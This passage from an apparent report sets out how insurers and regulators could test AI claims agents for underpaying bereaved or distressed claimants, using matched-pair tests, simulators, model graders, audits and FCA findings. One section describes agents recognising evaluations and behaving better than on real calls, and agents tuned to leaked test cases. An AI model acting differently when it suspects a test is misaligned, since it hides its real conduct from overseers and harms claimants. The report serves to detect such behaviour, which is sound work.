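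Better prompts may not make simulators behave more like people. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions using what they had learned about real customers, and its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend running broad comparisons with simulators and then repeating a smaller set with people. Testers also need to check that simulated claimants follow their scripts. Meyer and colleagues excluded 305 of 4,200 calls because the caller had skipped a request, hung up or otherwise departed from its instructions. If this happens in a matched-pair test, the tester should drop both calls before looking at the payouts.

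### AI graders and warm wording

Ordinary software can calculate the amount accepted and count abandoned claims. Judging whether a sentence was false or put pressure on the claimant requires reading the transcript, and when there are thousands of transcripts, another language model will usually do this.

Such graders tend to rate an agent's manner too highly. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than real customers did by more than half the length of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) similarly found that simulated shoppers judged their results more positively than people did. A grader with this bias could reward an agent for saying "I completely understand" even when the agent leaves out the hotel cover.

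Narrow questions help a model grade an agent reliably. Meyer and colleagues asked their model grader to check specific facts, such as whether the agent stated the right figure before the customer agreed to pay. It gave the same answer as a conventional program on 99.1% of checks. They also reviewed the cases where either of the two model graders they tried disagreed with the program. They found the model right in 7 and the program right in 8, so neither method is a perfect standard.

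The insurer can also test the grader with matched pairs. It adds or removes sympathetic sentences in 100 finished transcripts, without changing the facts, and has the model grade both versions of each. If the more sympathetic versions score better for accuracy, the grader is unreliable. A model from a different developer is safer than one grading its own replies, and people should recheck a random sample.

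Graders checking whether an agent pressures claimants also need to know each claimant's circumstances. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) had evaluators rate chatbots' advice on money and health. Replies to highly vulnerable users scored 5 out of 7 for safety when evaluators knew nothing about the user, but 3 when they knew the user's circumstances. "You can have the money today" may be harmless to a claimant with savings and much harder to resist for one whose rent is overdue.

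### Agents that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would on a real call. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Invented claims contain many clues that a call is a test, such as tidy names, round sums, an empty customer history and a caller who mentions a bereavement in the first line.

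The insurer can remove many of these clues by basing test claims on old files with the personal details changed, and by running some of them through the ordinary phone line. To measure the effect of the clues, it can run 440 pairs twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the gap between calm and grieving claimants is wider without the signs, the agent is probably reacting to them. The insurer can also compare tests with live calls. If the agent asks about the shed in 99% of tests but only 90% of real flood calls, the insurer should investigate, although the real calls may differ in other ways.

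The people and software that tune the agent can also fit it to the specific test cases. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples contained questions from the test. An insurer should hide some of its test claims from anyone who adjusts the agent, and replace those claims regularly.

### Involving people who have lost someone

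Bereaved people know things about these calls that a script writer won't, but asking them to help test the agent carries risks. Someone arranging a funeral may agree to anything the insurer suggests, particularly if she thinks refusing could affect her claim. Putting her through a conversation in which the agent tries to save the insurer money would be wrong even if she had signed a consent form.

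Bereaved people may also be willing to talk, even when it is painful. Dyregrov (2004) asked parents who had lost a child suddenly about taking part in research interviews. About three-quarters said it had been painful to some degree, but none regretted it. However, these parents had chosen to talk to researchers about their loss, which is very different from being asked to negotiate with an insurer.

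A reasonable compromise is to recruit people through a bereavement charity, at least a year after their loss, and pay them as advisers. None of them should have an open claim with the insurer. The advisers could correct the scripts, describe what they forgot or couldn't face, and mark the sentences in a transcript that would have hurt them or made them feel rushed. They should be able to stop at any time and have someone to talk to afterwards.

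Trained actors are a better choice for testing the conversations themselves. Medical schools already use them to teach students how to break bad news. An actor can hesitate, go silent and misunderstand a question in ways a simulator rarely does, and can stay in character when the agent asks something unexpected. Running 440 pairs of 20-minute calls would take nearly 300 hours of acting. Sixty pairs would take 40 hours, but would reliably detect only shortfalls of about 5.4% or more, so the smaller set is mainly useful for checking whether simulated claimants behave like the actors.

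Trying to put ordinary volunteers into the right mood is less promising. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people chatted with what they believed was an automated service, while a person typed the replies and tried to steer their emotions. Attempts to make the customer unhappy succeeded only 51% of the time. Grief would be much harder to produce, and it would be unethical to try.

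Recordings of real claims are the most realistic test material. The insurer should ask the claimant for permission after it has paid the claim, explain that the recording is for testing, and remove names and medical details. Claimants who were treated badly may be more likely to refuse, so the recordings will probably make the service look better than it was. A recorded claimant also can't answer new questions. Testers can use a recording for the opening of a call and as a model for how people speak, but an actor or simulator has to continue from there.

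### Checking payments after launch

Once the agent takes real claims, nobody knows the correct amounts in advance, but the insurer can compare what distressed claimants receive with what others with similar losses receive. It should judge similarity by facts that don't depend on the conversation, such as the depth of the flood, the size of the house and the type of cover. If it compares people who listed the same items, it will miss the main problem, because the claimant who forgot the lawnmower will be matched with someone who never had one.

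Comparing payouts on real claims requires far more claims than testing the agent with matched pairs. If payouts on similar houses have a standard deviation of 60% of their average, the insurer needs about 2,260 claims in each group to detect a 5% gap in average payout. A large insurer might collect that many in one bad winter, but a small one might need years.

A random audit is more direct. An assessor who doesn't work for the claims department picks closed claims at random, visits or phones the claimants, and works out what the insurer should have paid. The audit should include extra claims from distressed people and some that claimants dropped. The lost accounts at National Savings and Investments imply a serious error rate of roughly 1.5%. If an insurer's rate is the same, a thorough check of 200 claims has a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error.

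Reopened claims and upheld complaints are easier to count but harder to interpret. Reopened claims may rise because the first payments were too low, or because the insurer has started telling people they can come back. The average amount added when a claim reopens is more informative. For complaints, the insurer should track how many it or the ombudsman upholds per 1,000 claims, rather than the share of complaints upheld, which can fall because more people complain about trivial things.

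The insurer also needs to repeat the matched-pair test whenever it changes the agent. OpenAI says teams using Presence can compare each proposed change with the live version before a controlled rollout. Simulations check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and handed over when it should. An insurer would have to add the comparison between calm and distressed claimants.

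Changes to the software around the model are also a reason to retest. Six of the voice agents that Meyer and colleagues tested ran on the same language model, yet their completion rates ranged from 17% to 36% of calls, so the surrounding software makes a large difference. Background noise does too, which matters for someone phoning from a crowded evacuation centre. With a television on near the caller, completion across all the agents fell from 39% to 9%.

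Small losses can also add up. Suppose the insurer makes ten changes in a year, and each one costs distressed claimants 0.3% of what they are due. A test with 440 pairs will probably miss each loss, but together they come to 3%. The insurer should compare each new version with the original as well as with the version it replaces. It should also decide before launch how large a gap would make it withdraw the agent, since the decision will be harder once the savings are in the budget.

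### What the FCA found in July 2026

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), published on 27 July, examined how firms check that customers get good outcomes under the Consumer Duty. The regulator read board reports, requested information and surveyed 56 firms from various sectors. It concluded that collecting data doesn't by itself show that customers are doing well, and that firms should be able to explain what the data mean, what they did in response and whether it worked.

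Several of the weaknesses it found would hide underpayment by a claims agent. Some firms measured activity, such as conversion rates, instead of outcomes. Many could not explain the thresholds they set. Some grouped all vulnerable customers together, so a problem affecting only people with a recent life event, such as a bereavement, could disappear in the average. One firm agreed on a list of fixes for its live chat, but its staff were still passing customers from one person to another afterwards.

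Some firms in the examples of good practice defined a good outcome for each stage of a customer's dealings with them. For the first stage of a flood claim, that outcome might be "the record contains everything the water damaged". Others had a set procedure for mistakes: reopen the case, correct the result, tell the customer and coach the employee. An insurer using an AI agent should also search for every other claimant who got the same wrong answer, because an agent will often repeat a mistake that a person would make once.

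In one of the FCA's examples, a firm introduced in-app chat and later added an AI chatbot that looked for words suggesting vulnerability and sent those cases to a specialist team. Over six months, the firm's average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. Faster help is a benefit, but this example needs more caution because the FCA reports no figures on whether the answers were right. A claims agent that closed cases too early would produce the same improvement.

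Splitting vulnerable customers into smaller groups is difficult for firms with few of them, as one firm told the FCA. If an insurer has 150 bereaved claimants a year and payouts vary by 60%, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 14% or more. Having someone read all 150 files would work better. For larger groups, separate figures are worth the effort. In an FCA blog post about consumer finance, *What does 'fair value' look like in practice?*, Walters (2026) warns that firms that treat all their customers as one group struggle to see whether some are "quietly paying more, or getting less".

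Firms have some reason to act on the findings. *Consumer Duty* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that the FCA intends to use them in its future supervision. The FCA had 11 open investigations involving the Duty in July, according to the same law firm's *Consumer Duty View+* (2026).

### Who outside the firm could check

An insurer that tests its own agent has an incentive to choose easy claims and generous graders, and it keeps any money owed to claimants that the test misses. Someone outside the company should therefore be able to repeat the test.

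In the UK, the FCA is the obvious candidate because it can demand payment data from every insurer. It already works with firms through AI Live Testing, which supplied some of the examples in the FCA's October paper on AI. It could also keep a secret set of test claims and have its own actors take them through each insurer's agent. That would allow a fair comparison between firms and make it harder for them to tune their agents to the test. US state insurance departments, which can examine insurers' claim files, could do the same.

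The Financial Ombudsman Service could warn the FCA when the same agent keeps appearing in disputes, but it hears only from people who complain. An accounting or consulting firm can inspect everything, though the insurer chooses and pays it. Publishing the test method and the results, including the failures, would make the firm's inspection more credible.

Consumer groups are more independent but have less access. They can ask an agent general questions about cover, but they can't submit invented claims without the insurer's consent, because a false claim may be fraud. Companies that act for claimants, such as Mighty, may have better evidence. After a few thousand cases against the same insurer, such a company could compare the insurer's first offers to people in similar accidents and see whether those who had mentioned money trouble were offered less. The company sells a rival service, so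 someone else would need to check its figures too.

These outsiders can do little without records. In the invented motor claim from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, the FCA visits a year later and asks for the file on outcomes for vulnerable customers. By then the insurer may have changed its model, instructions and supplier several times. The insurer should keep each version of the instructions, its test results and a list of the claims handled under it, so that an examiner can connect a low payment to the version of the agent that took the call.
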